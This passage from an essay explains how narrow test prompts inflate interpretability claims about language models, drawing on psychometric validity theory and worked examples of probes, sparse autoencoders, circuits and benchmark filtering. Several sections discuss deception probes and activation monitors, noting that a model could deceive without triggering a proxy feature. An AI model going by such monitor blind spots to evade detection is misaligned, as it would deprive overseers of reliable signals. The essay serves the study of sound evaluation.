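# How the choice of test prompts inflates claims about what language models represent

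## Interpretability claims and the prompts they are tested on

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Research on language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often produces claims that a particular part of a model's internals corresponds to a particular concept, such as deception, harmfulness, politeness or the Golden Gate Bridge. These claims interest people who worry about AI safety because a reliable internal sign of deception would be useful even when a model's answers look fine.

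To check a statement of this form, researchers choose texts, run the language model on them, and examine what happens inside it. The concept usually covers far more than the chosen texts do. For example, people can ask for harmful things in any language, at any length, politely or in slang, while a test set may hold a few hundred sentences in one style. The choice of texts can therefore make a finding look more general than it is.

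### What there is to look at inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two working parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives; each adds its output to the vector already there. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step for one token as

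h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the token's vector after layer l, a(l) is what attention adds and f(l) is what the feed-forward part adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Activations are the numbers that a model computes on a particular text, for example in the residual stream. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. An activation vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and we can measure how far it lies along a given direction. Much of the field assumes that concepts correspond to such directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

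Attention can draw on all the preceding text, so the vector at the end of a prompt may reflect the prompt's length, language, punctuation and layout as well as its topic. A direction that appears to represent harm in one set of prompts may instead represent any of these properties.

### Four tools and their test items

In a hypothetical case, a team at an AI company wants to know whether it can use its chat model's activations to detect when a user has asked for something harmful. It can choose from four standard tools, each with its own kind of test case. We will call a test case of any kind an item, the term psychologists and examiners use for a single question on a test.

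A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one that detects harmful prompts, a team collects prompts, labels each one harmful or harmless, records the activations h at some layer, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for the harmful prompts. The team then tests the probe on labelled prompts that it kept out of the fitting. It either writes these prompts or borrows a dataset built for another purpose, and whoever labelled them decided what counts as harmful. Barez and colleagues recommend a safeguard called a control task, which involves training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. This exposes a probe that is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. But the control task changes only the labels, so it offers little protection if all the harmful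 prompts share something besides harm.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the learned directions, and the f's measure how strongly each direction is active. Training penalises both the error of the rewriting and the total size of the f's, and the second penalty keeps nearly all of the f's at zero on any given token. Each direction, with its f, is a feature. Rai and colleagues instead use the word for the property of the text that the activations encode, which assumes that the match between direction and property is already settled. Training does not specify which concepts the features should represent. Afterwards, a person or another language model names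 a feature by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly.

The typical test items for an SAE feature are the texts that activate it most strongly, drawn from a body of text the researchers supply. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model, and illustrated features with examples from the 20 texts that activated each one most. For four features, they also had a language model rate how well the text matched the label for roughly 1,000 activations each, both weak and strong. They were testing what they call specificity, and statisticians call precision, which means that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. Because this check includes only texts that activate the feature, it cannot find texts that contain the concept but do not activate the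 feature. Templeton and colleagues say they chose these four features for their straightforward interpretations, and they analyse randomly sampled features separately.

Suppose the team trains an SAE and finds a feature whose top-activating texts are all requests for help with something dangerous, such as poisons, break-ins or stolen card numbers. The team labels the feature "harmful request".

A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that together carry out a task. To find one, researchers run the model on a matched pair of prompts, one clean and one corrupted, such as "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" and "How do I pick my neighbour's gift?" They swap the activations of one component at a time between the two runs and keep the components whose swap changes some measure of the output, for instance how strongly the model prefers the first word of a refusal to the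 first word of a helpful answer. The method works most easily when the two prompts line up word for word and the answer shows in a single token, so researchers tend to write pairs from a template, a fixed sentence with slots to fill. As Barez and colleagues put it, researchers in this line of work define the capability of interest "as a dataset of queries that exercise it", so the choice of pairs determines which capability the claim is about as well as how it is tested.

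A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations, at a strength they choose, to push its output towards a concept. A common way to build one is to average the activations over prompts that show the concept and subtract the average over prompts that do not. Researchers therefore use prompts both to build the vector and to test it. They often test it on questions with two options, such as (A) help and (B) decline, because the shift in probability from one letter to the other is easy to measure, but users of a chat assistant seldom ask it to answer with a letter.

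### Three claims from one experiment

Back to the "harmful request" feature. To check the label, the team writes 200 harmful prompts, all short English questions of the "How do I…" sort, and finds that the feature fires on every one. It then writes 200 harmless questions on the same pattern and compares the activations. The team could now report any of these:

1. The sample claim: the feature fires on these 200 prompts.
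2. The same-kind claim: it separates harmful from harmless prompts of this kind.
3. The usage claim: it tracks harmful requests in real usage.

The sample claim describes what the model did on the tested prompts, and anyone with the model and those prompts can confirm it. The same-kind claim also covers prompts that nobody has written yet, but only those the same people would produce in the same way. Ordinary sampling statistics can support this generalization, and testing more prompts makes it more reliable.

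The usage claim is about target usage, the whole range of inputs the claim is meant to cover. For a deployed assistant, this includes long conversations, pasted documents, code, role-play and dozens of languages. Testing another 2,000 "How do I…" questions would narrow the error bars on the same-kind claim but add hardly any support for the usage claim, because they would still be short English questions.

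The same-kind claim also needs a measure of how well the feature separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Each prompt's score is the feature's activation, and a yes-or-no detector flags every prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. Sensitivity is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so one means little without the other. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), for example, used a threshold that flagged at most 5% of the benign sessions in its validation data, and reported how much harmful material the detector caught at that threshold.

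AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. Because only the order of the scores matters, AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but relying on it is risky when running one. If every score rises by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but a fixed threshold may flag far more harmless prompts than before. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies a practical version of this problem, in which developers update a language model but keep the old probe and its threshold.

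All these numbers depend on the test prompts. If the team's harmless prompts ask about bread and holidays, the feature may score well by picking up any mention of crime. If they are questions from locksmiths, toxicologists and crime novelists, the same feature in the same model may score much worse. The choice matters a good deal in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google case study on detecting cyber-offensive prompts sent to one of its models, points out that such prompts closely resemble common and valuable requests from people who defend computer systems.

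### How the wording outruns the test

A paper on the invented feature would probably say that the feature *represents* harmful requests, or that the model *encodes* harmfulness along this direction, rather than that the feature "fires on 200 short English questions". Neither of the first two wordings mentions any prompts, so readers have no reason to think the claim is limited, and they take away the usage claim.

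Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, tried to count how often claims are worded more strongly than their evidence supports. They ranked both wording and methods on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest is association (A goes along with B), expressed by phrases such as "fires when" and "predicts". The middle one is intervention (changing A changes B), expressed by phrases such as "mediates". The top is counterfactual (on this input, B would have been different if A had been), expressed by phrases such as "encodes" and "represents". They examined 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording was on a higher rung than the method.

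That figure is uncertain because language models did most of the annotating, and when seven of them repeated the job with the same instructions, the share of overstated claims ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues also note that phrases like "the circuit" may just be naming habits, and they warn against citing their count as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. The ladder measures causal strength rather than breadth, so even a perfect intervention on 200 short English questions gives evidence only about short English questions. Joshi and colleagues list generalising beyond a single distribution among the common patterns, but they don't count it separately. There is therefore decent evidence that strong wording is common, but weaker evidence on how often it overstates *breadth*.

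They also explain why a feature's label depends on the prompts. Suppose a feature lines up with honesty on a set of contrasting examples in which the honest texts are also the formal ones. Then "formality" fits the data exactly as well as "honesty". On their account, the label applies to the feature and the set of examples together, and calling it simply "the honesty feature" leaves out the examples.

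There is a case for leaving test conditions out of individual claims, since specialists know the conventions and a list of conditions in every sentence would be tedious to read. When introducing two of their features, Templeton and colleagues promise to "demonstrate that they track very abstract concepts", but they also write that more work is needed to establish that their interpretations capture what the features do. A specialist will read both statements, while a policy-maker may well see only the first, so the omission becomes harder to defend as such claims influence more decisions about safety.

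### What current evaluation asks about the items

Barez and colleagues write that interpretability researchers have no shared standard for testing their methods. Researchers judge SAEs by how accurately and sparsely they reconstruct activations, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how much they change the output. The survey lists cherry-picking among the field's persistent problems. Papers often report results on carefully selected examples, on a narrow distribution, or on capabilities where the method does well, and may leave out failures and coverage figures.

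As a remedy, the survey proposes five dimensions of evaluation: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Some of its measures are relevant to the choice of test prompts. Behavioural coverage is the share of inputs on which the identified components have an effect above some minimum, so a circuit that matters on only a third of the prompts would have a coverage of one third. Paraphrase consistency measures whether the effect stays the same when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, and equals 1 if the effect is identical across all rewordings.

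These are improvements, but they take the choice of prompts as given. Both formulas average over a behaviour B, which is a set of prompts the researcher specifies at the outset. Coverage over B can therefore be 100% even if B contains only 200 short English questions. The survey comes closest to addressing this in its advice on probes, where it recommends coverage under different distributions but does not say which distributions would be enough to justify the label.

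So none of these measures shows how much of a good score for the "harmful request" feature is due to the concept and how much is due to the choice of test prompts. Psychologists and educational testers have long faced the same problem with exams and questionnaires. They discuss it as a question of validity, which is roughly whether the evidence supports how people interpret a score.

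## What it means for a claim about a feature to be valid

In the early 1950s, psychologists had two main ways to show that a test worked. They could compare its scores with an outside standard, called a criterion, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis or a worker's later performance. Or they could define a universe of tasks, such as every word on a spelling syllabus, and draw the test from it. We could check the invented "harmful request" feature either way. Human labels on prompts would be the criterion. The universe would be everything people type into the assistant, and the test prompts would be a sample of it.

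*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses the many cases where neither check is good enough. Nobody has a complete list of anxious behaviours, and a psychiatrist's rating may be no better than the test. In one of the paper's examples, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The tester wants to know about a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl define as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

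### Constructs and the laws around them

Their worked example is a test X whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. Using the scores only to predict sweating needs no further justification. Claiming that test X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because academic ambition could produce the same correlation. If the test measures anxiety, scores should also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an existing anxiety scale, and in the example they do (.45 and .68). If it measures ambition, scores should correlate with social class and career aims, but those correlations are negligible.

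Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relations a nomological network. The relations may be rough and statistical, and they may connect observations, constructs, or a construct and an observation. Some of them have to reach observations, or nothing could count against the theory. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so a researcher has to describe the network before others can accept or reject the test. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. "Deception" has this problem too, since people disagree about whether it covers bluffing in a game, playing a dishonest character or leaving something out.

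A small network of laws about harmful requests might include that translating a request does not change how harmful it is, that chat models refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones, and that a grim topic does not make a question harmful. Each law predicts something about the feature's activations that the team can check.

The network also changes how to interpret agreement with labels. Cronbach and Meehl expect only a coarse match between a test and the groups it should separate. An intelligence question that correlated .95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because age is not intelligence. Similarly, if a deception probe perfectly separates prompts that tell the model to lie from prompts that tell it to be honest, it may be detecting the instruction rather than deception.

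"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) treats validity as a matter of degree, which data can sometimes bound. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the shared variance, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that partly reflects creativity, a tentative estimate is that creativity accounts for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation. More studies could narrow that range, but Cronbach and Meehl thought researchers could rarely settle on a single figure.

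### Two ways for a score to go wrong

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, combined all these kinds of evidence into a single concept of validity. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. Validity belongs to the interpretation, so the same test can support one interpretation of its scores but not another. The profession later adopted this as its official position. The chapter *Validity* in the American standards for educational and psychological testing calls it incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without specifying the interpretation and use.

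Messick names two main threats to validity, and most tests have some of both. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. The standards chapter gives the example of an anxiety test that covers only bodily reactions and leaves out emotions and thoughts. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary because of something other than the construct, as when a mathematics test has such wordy questions that it partly measures reading.

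The irrelevant part of a test can raise or lower scores. Wordy questions on a mathematics test lower the scores of weak readers who know the mathematics, which Messick calls irrelevant difficulty. Irrelevant easiness occurs when a clue in the wording or format lets people answer correctly without the skill being tested.

Researchers must decide what a construct includes before they can tell what is irrelevant to it. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might count as contamination in a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers' standards include it in a broader construct called mathematical power. Similarly, if a team's harm feature fires on crime novels, the team must decide whether the concept includes fictional harm before calling this an error.

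### Two ways to apply the vocabulary to a feature

These terms come from tests taken by people. Interpretability has no test-taker, so we can sensibly assign the roles in two ways. In the first, which we can call the instrument reading, the feature or probe is an instrument, like a thermometer, that measures each input. In the second, the exam reading, researchers test a claim about the feature, and the prompts are the exam questions.

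| | Instrument reading | Exam reading |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers want to know about | each input, or the language model's state as it processes that input | a claim about a feature, probe, circuit or steering vector |
| What does the measuring | the feature or probe | the set of test prompts |
| Item | no counterpart | one prompt or pair of prompts |
| Score | the activation on one input | a summary over many prompts, such as AUROC |
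| Construct | harmfulness, or deception | how well the feature tracks harmfulness across target usage |
| Construct underrepresentation | the feature responds to only some kinds of harmful request | the prompts include only some kinds of harmful request |
| Construct-irrelevant variance | the activation changes with something besides harm, such as language | the AUROC changes with something besides tracking harm, such as crime words in every harmful prompt |

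Probes and features give a number for every input, so both readings fit them. The instrument reading is better for asking what a feature responds to, including whether it covers its whole concept and whether a prompt's template changes its value. The exam reading is better for asking how the choice of prompts affects a reported result. Only the exam reading applies to circuits and steering vectors, because they do not measure inputs.

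The readings need to be kept apart because the complaint "the test was too narrow" can refer to the feature or to the prompts. The worst case is when both are narrow in the same way. Suppose the "harmful request" feature fires only on English questions, and the team tests it only on English questions. The feature misses most of the world's harmful requests, but its measured sensitivity is 100% because the test includes none of the requests it misses. A few dozen requests in German or Hindi would expose the problem.

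A test has irrelevant easiness when it contains clues that let people answer correctly without the ability being tested. A set of prompts has a similar flaw when only the harmful ones mention crime. A feature that detects crime words can then score well as a measure of harmfulness, even though variation in crime vocabulary is irrelevant variance.

### Kane's chain of inferences

Messick's account lists many kinds of evidence but doesn't say where to begin. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, answered this with an approach based on arguments, which he set out most fully in 2013. The tester first writes an interpretation/use argument, which spells out every inference between the raw responses and the final claim or decision, with the assumptions behind each one. The tester then builds a validity argument, which weighs the evidence for and against those assumptions. Freiesleben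 and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compress the idea into a formula:

M ∧ A → I

Here M is the measurement, A the set of assumptions and I the inference, so a result supports a conclusion only together with A.

Kane once illustrated the approach with a placement test that sends new students to either remedial algebra or calculus. The usual chain has four steps, and for a test like that they run roughly as follows:

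1. Scoring turns a student's answers into a mark. This assumes that the marking rules reward the right things and that markers apply them consistently.
2. Generalisation goes from the mark on these questions to the mark the student would get, on average, across all the questions the exam might have contained. This assumes that the questions are a fair sample of those possible ones and that there are enough of them.
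3. Extrapolation goes from exam questions in general to algebra as the student will meet it in a calculus course. This assumes that both call for the same skills and that exam conditions don't distort the result.
4. Decision goes from the student's estimated skill to a place in one of the courses. This assumes that students above the cut-off do well in calculus, that students below it gain from remedial work, and that the cost of misplacing some of them is acceptable.

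The steps people most often confuse are the second and third. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, published by the exam body Cambridge Assessment, explains the difference using two sets of tasks. Kane's universe of generalisation contains the tasks that the assessment might reasonably have included, given its syllabus. It is only part of the target domain, which contains every possible task that draws on the trait. The "same-kind claim" about harmful requests concerns only the universe of generalisation, while the "usage claim" extends to the wider target domain.

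Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for generalisation: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. By the law of large numbers, the average error on the test is then close to the expected error on new draws from the same distribution. All three conditions can hold when every test prompt is a short English question, so meeting them supports the same-kind claim but not the usage claim.

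This version of the procedure ends by constraining the inference. When the evidence for an assumption is weak, the researcher narrows the claim until the evidence supports it and then checks the narrower claim. Narrowing the claim, including in the paper's title, is a better response to a failed extrapolation than only mentioning the failure under limitations.

A weakness of this approach, as Messick pointed out, is that an argument can leave out the assumption that matters. In his placement example, Kane never examined the use of a single total mark, which lets strong work on some algebra skills make up for weak work on others that calculus also requires. Similarly, a detector can do so well on English prompts that its failure on Thai ones barely changes an AUROC pooled over all prompts, and an argument that takes the pooled figure for granted will not reveal this.

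### Must the language model contain a deception variable?

Some theorists think that all this has obscured a simple question. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. In the dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom argues that nobody can measure something that does not exist, and that if it exists but does not affect the scores, the test measures something else or nothing. On this view, networks, judgements and consequences may help people find out whether a test is valid, but they do not make it valid.

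On this causal account, "this is the deception feature" is true only if the language model has a deception variable and that variable affects the feature's activation, just as "this dial shows the oil pressure" is true only if there is oil pressure and it moves the dial. On the argument-based account, the claim about the feature is shorthand for a set of inferences that people want to draw, and it is as good as the support for those inferences. So the two accounts seem to disagree about whether the model must have a deception variable.

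If harmfulness is a property of the request, which exists whether or not any model reads it, the existence condition is easy to meet except in borderline cases. The causal condition is harder to judge than it looks, because rewriting a harmless request as a harmful one usually adds crime words too, and a feature that detects crime words would respond to the change. To tell whether the feature measures harm, one has to know how the change in the prompt affects the activation. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study the processes by which an attribute affects scores, which interpretability researchers are unusually well placed to do.

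Deception by the model is a harder case. A model can produce the same false sentence as a lie or as an honest mistake, so a lie detector needs to measure some state of the model that differs between the two. Such a state may exist, but the model might instead produce deceptive answers through several mechanisms with nothing in common except that their answers look deceptive to people. In that case there is no single variable to find, and on the causal account a claim to have measured it is invalid however high the AUROC. On the argument-based account, the team could still defend a smaller claim, such as that high scores pick out transcripts that reviewers would call deceptive.

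For some purposes the smaller claim is enough. A company that wants to send suspicious transcripts to human reviewers can use any signal that correlates with deception, as long as the correlation holds on the transcripts the company will actually see. Demanding a real variable is much more reasonable when someone wants to infer *honesty* from an inactive feature. If the feature is only a common side effect of deception, the model could deceive without activating it, and nobody would notice. Knowing the mechanism also gives a reason to expect the same behaviour on untested inputs.

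The causal account does not measure how broadly a feature responds. In Borsboom's version, validity is all-or-nothing and concerns only whether a test measures the right attribute. How well the test measures it is a separate question for technical psychometrics. A feature that responds to deception, but only weakly and only in English, could therefore count as valid. This use of the word is defensible, but it leaves open how far a result extends beyond the prompts tested. Kane's chain is most useful for judging that, while the causal account is most useful for judging *what* a feature measures.

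### What researchers who study benchmarks have chosen

Researchers who write about benchmarks, the standard question sets for comparing AI models, have had the same argument about words like "reasoning". Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, finds the causal account too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning beyond behaving in certain ways. One reply is that interpretability could find the real internal variables, but Freiesleben judges its results too fragmentary, since they mostly concern narrow concepts such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition.

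That reply risks being circular. If benchmark researchers rely on interpretability to show that a capability exists inside a model, someone has to validate the interpretability claim first. Showing that a circuit is active on the benchmark's own questions would not be enough, because the choice of those questions is part of what is in doubt.

Freiesleben thinks the argument-based account gives too little help in saying what the construct is. The paper therefore returns to Cronbach and Meehl and recommends drawing up a nomological network before writing any test questions. For reasoning, it suggests starting from an established theory of human abilities that specifies how reasoning relates to working memory, processing speed and other abilities, though language models may need a different one. Borsboom had objected that such networks can give few psychological terms a definite meaning. Freiesleben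 answers that psychologists had sparse networks because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas it is easy to run another benchmark on a language model.

More tests help validate a claim about a feature only if they differ in the right ways. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, the test questions came only from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% relied on such datasets in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined set of tasks. Nearly half of the benchmarks that defined what they measured used a contested definition, such as one of "harmlessness". Connecting many such benchmarks would produce a dense network, but some of its links would reflect shared habits in choosing questions.

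Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt the argument-based account but deny that anyone has to choose one account for good. In their view, the causal account defines validity, and the argument-based account provides a way to find out whether a claim has it. Freiesleben reports a similar proposal in which the nomological network supplies the theory. This division suits interpretability well. A team would state what it means by deception, trace whether deception causes the feature to change, and set out the inferences from its prompts to real usage. People could still disagree if the model turns out to have no unified deception variable. Someone who holds the causal view will then withdraw the label, while someone who holds the argument-based view may keep it with a narrower meaning.

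### One language model instead of a population

All of these theories were developed for groups of people. Cronbach and Meehl ask which constructs account for the variance in test performance, and that variance usually comes from differences between people. An interpretability team often studies a single language model with one set of weights, so one might doubt that the theory applies.

Psychologists have a similar worry about measurement models, the statistical models that link item scores to a construct. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a measurement model of differences between people does not apply to any individual person. Differences in intelligence might explain why Ann outscores Bob even if no quantity called intelligence is at work inside Ann. To draw causal conclusions about Ann, researchers have to model what happens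 within her.

The instrument reading largely answers the objection. The population there consists of inputs, and activations vary across inputs much as scores vary across people. All of that variation occurs inside one system, so a conclusion about it doesn't require an inference from a group to an individual. Researchers can also change the system's internals directly and observe the effect, which is the kind of individual-level evidence that Borsboom and colleagues ask for.

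The older theorists also allowed for this. Cronbach and Meehl describe experiments that induce a change within a person, for instance by giving instructions meant to make them more personally invested in a task, and then check whether the test detects it. Messick says that scores may describe situations, objects and institutions as well as people.

A language model fits one assumption of classical test theory better than a person does. The theory defines a person's true score as their average score over endless repetitions of the same test. People remember the questions, so the definition requires imagining that they are brainwashed between sittings, which is how one of Borsboom's lecturers introduced it to a class. A language model with fixed weights and a fresh prompt starts each run with no memory of the last.

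The objection has more force against the exam reading. Many standard statistics, such as how well a question separates strong candidates from weak ones, need a large number of candidates, and a claim about one feature supplies only one. Researchers can get more by training many probes or testing many language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses benchmark results from many models and shows how this approach can mislead. When Kearns applied the standard psychological method, the main "capability" it identified appeared to be a stand-in for model size. A measurement model that represented size separately removed this factor and fitted the data better. But such an analysis describes how models differ from one another, and a claim about one model's deception feature still needs evidence from inside that model. If the developers retrain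 the model, it becomes a new subject and the claim needs new evidence.

An exam board can say fairly exactly who its candidates are, but nobody can list the prompts that an assistant will receive next year. Two hundred prompts from one template also resemble each other far more than two hundred people do, so they carry less information than you would expect from their number. An interpretability team therefore has to define its own population of inputs and explain how it drew its prompts from that population.

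## How selecting prompts that suit the method raises the score

Interpretability teams usually test on prompts that the language model can handle and the method can process, rather than on a random sample of what users type. We can call this selection by fit. It differs from cherry-picking because nobody has to look at the results first or want a particular answer. Each exclusion tends to have a sensible reason, which researchers often state in their methods sections. The selection becomes a problem when someone treats the score on the remaining prompts as the score on all prompts.

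### Limits of the model and limits of the method

Researchers leave out some prompts because the language model cannot do the task on them. To study how a model adds, for instance, they look at sums it gets right. This removes cases where the behaviour breaks down or works differently. They leave out other prompts because the method cannot process them, even though the model can do the task. The answer may be three tokens long, for example, when the method scores only one. The model's behaviour on these prompts may be normal, but nobody has measured it.

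*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods and documents both kinds of exclusion. Half of the benchmark scores methods that find circuits, and the other half scores methods that locate a variable in the model's activations, such as the carried 1 in an addition. To test a proposed location, researchers take two sums, say 17 + 25, which carries a 1, and 30 + 47, which does not. They copy the supposed carry features from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25. If those features hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of pairs on which the model's output matches the prediction of a simple hand-written algorithm.

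In this half of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues drop every example where the model answers the original input or any of its paired inputs incorrectly. Meta's Llama-3.1 8B gets 96% of the additions right, so it loses few examples. Google's smaller Gemma-2 2B gets only 65% of additions and 43% of subtractions right. The share of pairs that survive can be even lower, because the model has to answer both members correctly. For addition, about 42% of Gemma's pairs would survive if its errors on the two members were independent (0.65 × 0.65), and 65% would survive if it always failed on both together.

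Mueller and colleagues built their tasks to fit the limits of the method. In one task, the model is given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave an apple to", and the correct next word is "Mary". They generated 40,000 of these sentences, using only names that are a single token in every model they tested. With a one-token answer, researchers can measure the model's preference directly from its next-token probabilities. The arithmetic questions use numbers of at most two digits in six fixed templates. Gemma and Qwen-2.5 split numbers into separate digits, so the circuit half of the benchmark excludes them from arithmetic and reports arithmetic results only for Llama.

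Copying activations between prompts is difficult when the prompts differ in length. If the important word is the ninth token of one prompt and the fourteenth of the other, copying from position nine to position nine fails to match the two words. The easy fix is to use only pairs of equal length, but this rules out most natural rewordings. For finding variables, MIB is less restrictive and lets a method specify a position by its role, such as the letter of the correct answer, wherever that letter falls. Researchers can therefore sometimes improve the method instead of narrowing the prompts.

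Researchers can also select settings, such as which layer to report. A variable may be easy to find in one layer and hard to find in the next, so a paper that reports only the best layer makes the method look better than it usually is. Mueller and colleagues report both the average over layers and the best layer. For the carry variable in Llama, distributed alignment search, which learns directions from labelled examples, scores 54% on average and 65% at its best layer. The average is closer to how well the method finds carries overall. The 65% is the relevant figure for a claim about that one layer, although picking the highest of many scores biases the result upward.

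MIB deserves credit for stating its exclusions plainly, and its private test set for the "Mary and John" task uses names and objects that are missing from the public data. It also includes school science questions because hardly anyone had studied them in this way, and it warns that working on the same few tasks can lead to progress only on narrow distributions. The filter did not guarantee good results, since even on pairs where Gemma gets both sums right, the best score for its carry variable is 44%.

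### How much the score rises

Suppose a team wants to know how often its feature gives the right result across target usage. Let m be success on one input, 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let S be 1 for inputs that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, and let s be the share that pass. The true average is then

E[m] = s · E[m | S=1] + (1 − s) · E[m | S=0]

where E means "the average of" and the bar means "among inputs with". The team measures only E[m | S=1], the average among inputs that pass. Subtracting the true average from it gives the inflation:

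E[m | S=1] − E[m] = (1 − s) · (E[m | S=1] − E[m | S=0])

The inflation equals the share of inputs the team left out, multiplied by the difference in success rate between the inputs it kept and those it left out.

Suppose that short English questions make up 20% of what users type, and that the "harmful request" feature classifies 95% of them correctly but only 60% of everything else. Its true average accuracy is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67. The team reports 0.95, so the inflation is 0.28. If short English questions made up 90% of what users type, the same accuracies would give an inflation of only 0.035.

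There is another way to write the same quantity:

E[m | S=1] − E[m] = Cov(S, m) / s

Cov(S, m) is the covariance between passing the filter and succeeding. It is positive if success is more common among inputs that pass. Here it is 0.056, and dividing it by 0.2 gives 0.28, as before. A small s does not inflate the score by itself. A random sample of 1% of all prompts has an s of 0.01, but its covariance with success is zero on average, so it does not inflate the score on average. The covariance can also be negative. If a team tests its detector mostly on prompts that people wrote to fool it, the score will probably be too low.

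For the addition test, the covariance is almost guaranteed to be positive. The hand-written algorithm always adds correctly, so when the language model gets a sum wrong, its output will rarely match the algorithm's. Suppose half of Gemma's pairs pass the filter and none of the others would have matched. A score of 44% on the pairs that pass would then be 22% over all pairs. Whether the excluded pairs should count depends on the claim being made.

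The same reasoning applies to AUROC if we treat each pair of one harmful and one harmless prompt as the item. The filter then keeps a smaller share of pairs than of prompts. If 20% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless prompts pass, only 4% of pairs remain.

Usually nobody knows how well the feature does on the excluded inputs. In the example, the reported 0.95 is then compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.19, if the feature fails on all of them, to 0.99, if it never fails. More short English questions would mostly just shrink the error bar around 0.95. The standard error of an average success rate p over n independent prompts is √(p(1−p)/n), which gives:

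| Short English questions tested | 95% error bar around 0.95 | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ± 0.030 | 0.28 |
| 2,000 | ± 0.010 | 0.28 |
| 20,000 | ± 0.003 | 0.28 |

With 20,000 prompts, the result looks very precise but is just as far from the true average of 0.67. A random sample of 100 excluded prompts would help far more. The team would expect about 60 successes and could estimate the true average at 0.67, give or take 0.08, by weighting the results for included and excluded prompts by their shares of usage.

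To make this repair, the team needs a value of m for the excluded prompts. If it left them out because the language model got them wrong, it can usually run the test on them anyway and record the result. If the method cannot process them, there may be no m to record. For example, a measure based on the probability of one token gives no result for an answer that takes a paragraph. The team then has to find a measure that works on both kinds of prompt or limit the claim to the kind it can measure.

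### Deleting exam questions that do not fit

Educational testers argued about a similar practice in the 1970s. The dispute concerned a measurement model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch had published in 1960. For one person answering one question, it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c

where p is the probability of a correct answer, b depends only on the person's ability and c only on how easy the question is. The equation is simple because it assumes a lot. It gives each person a single ability, and it puts the questions in the same order of difficulty for everybody. It also requires that, for any given person, the answer to one question does not affect the answer to another.

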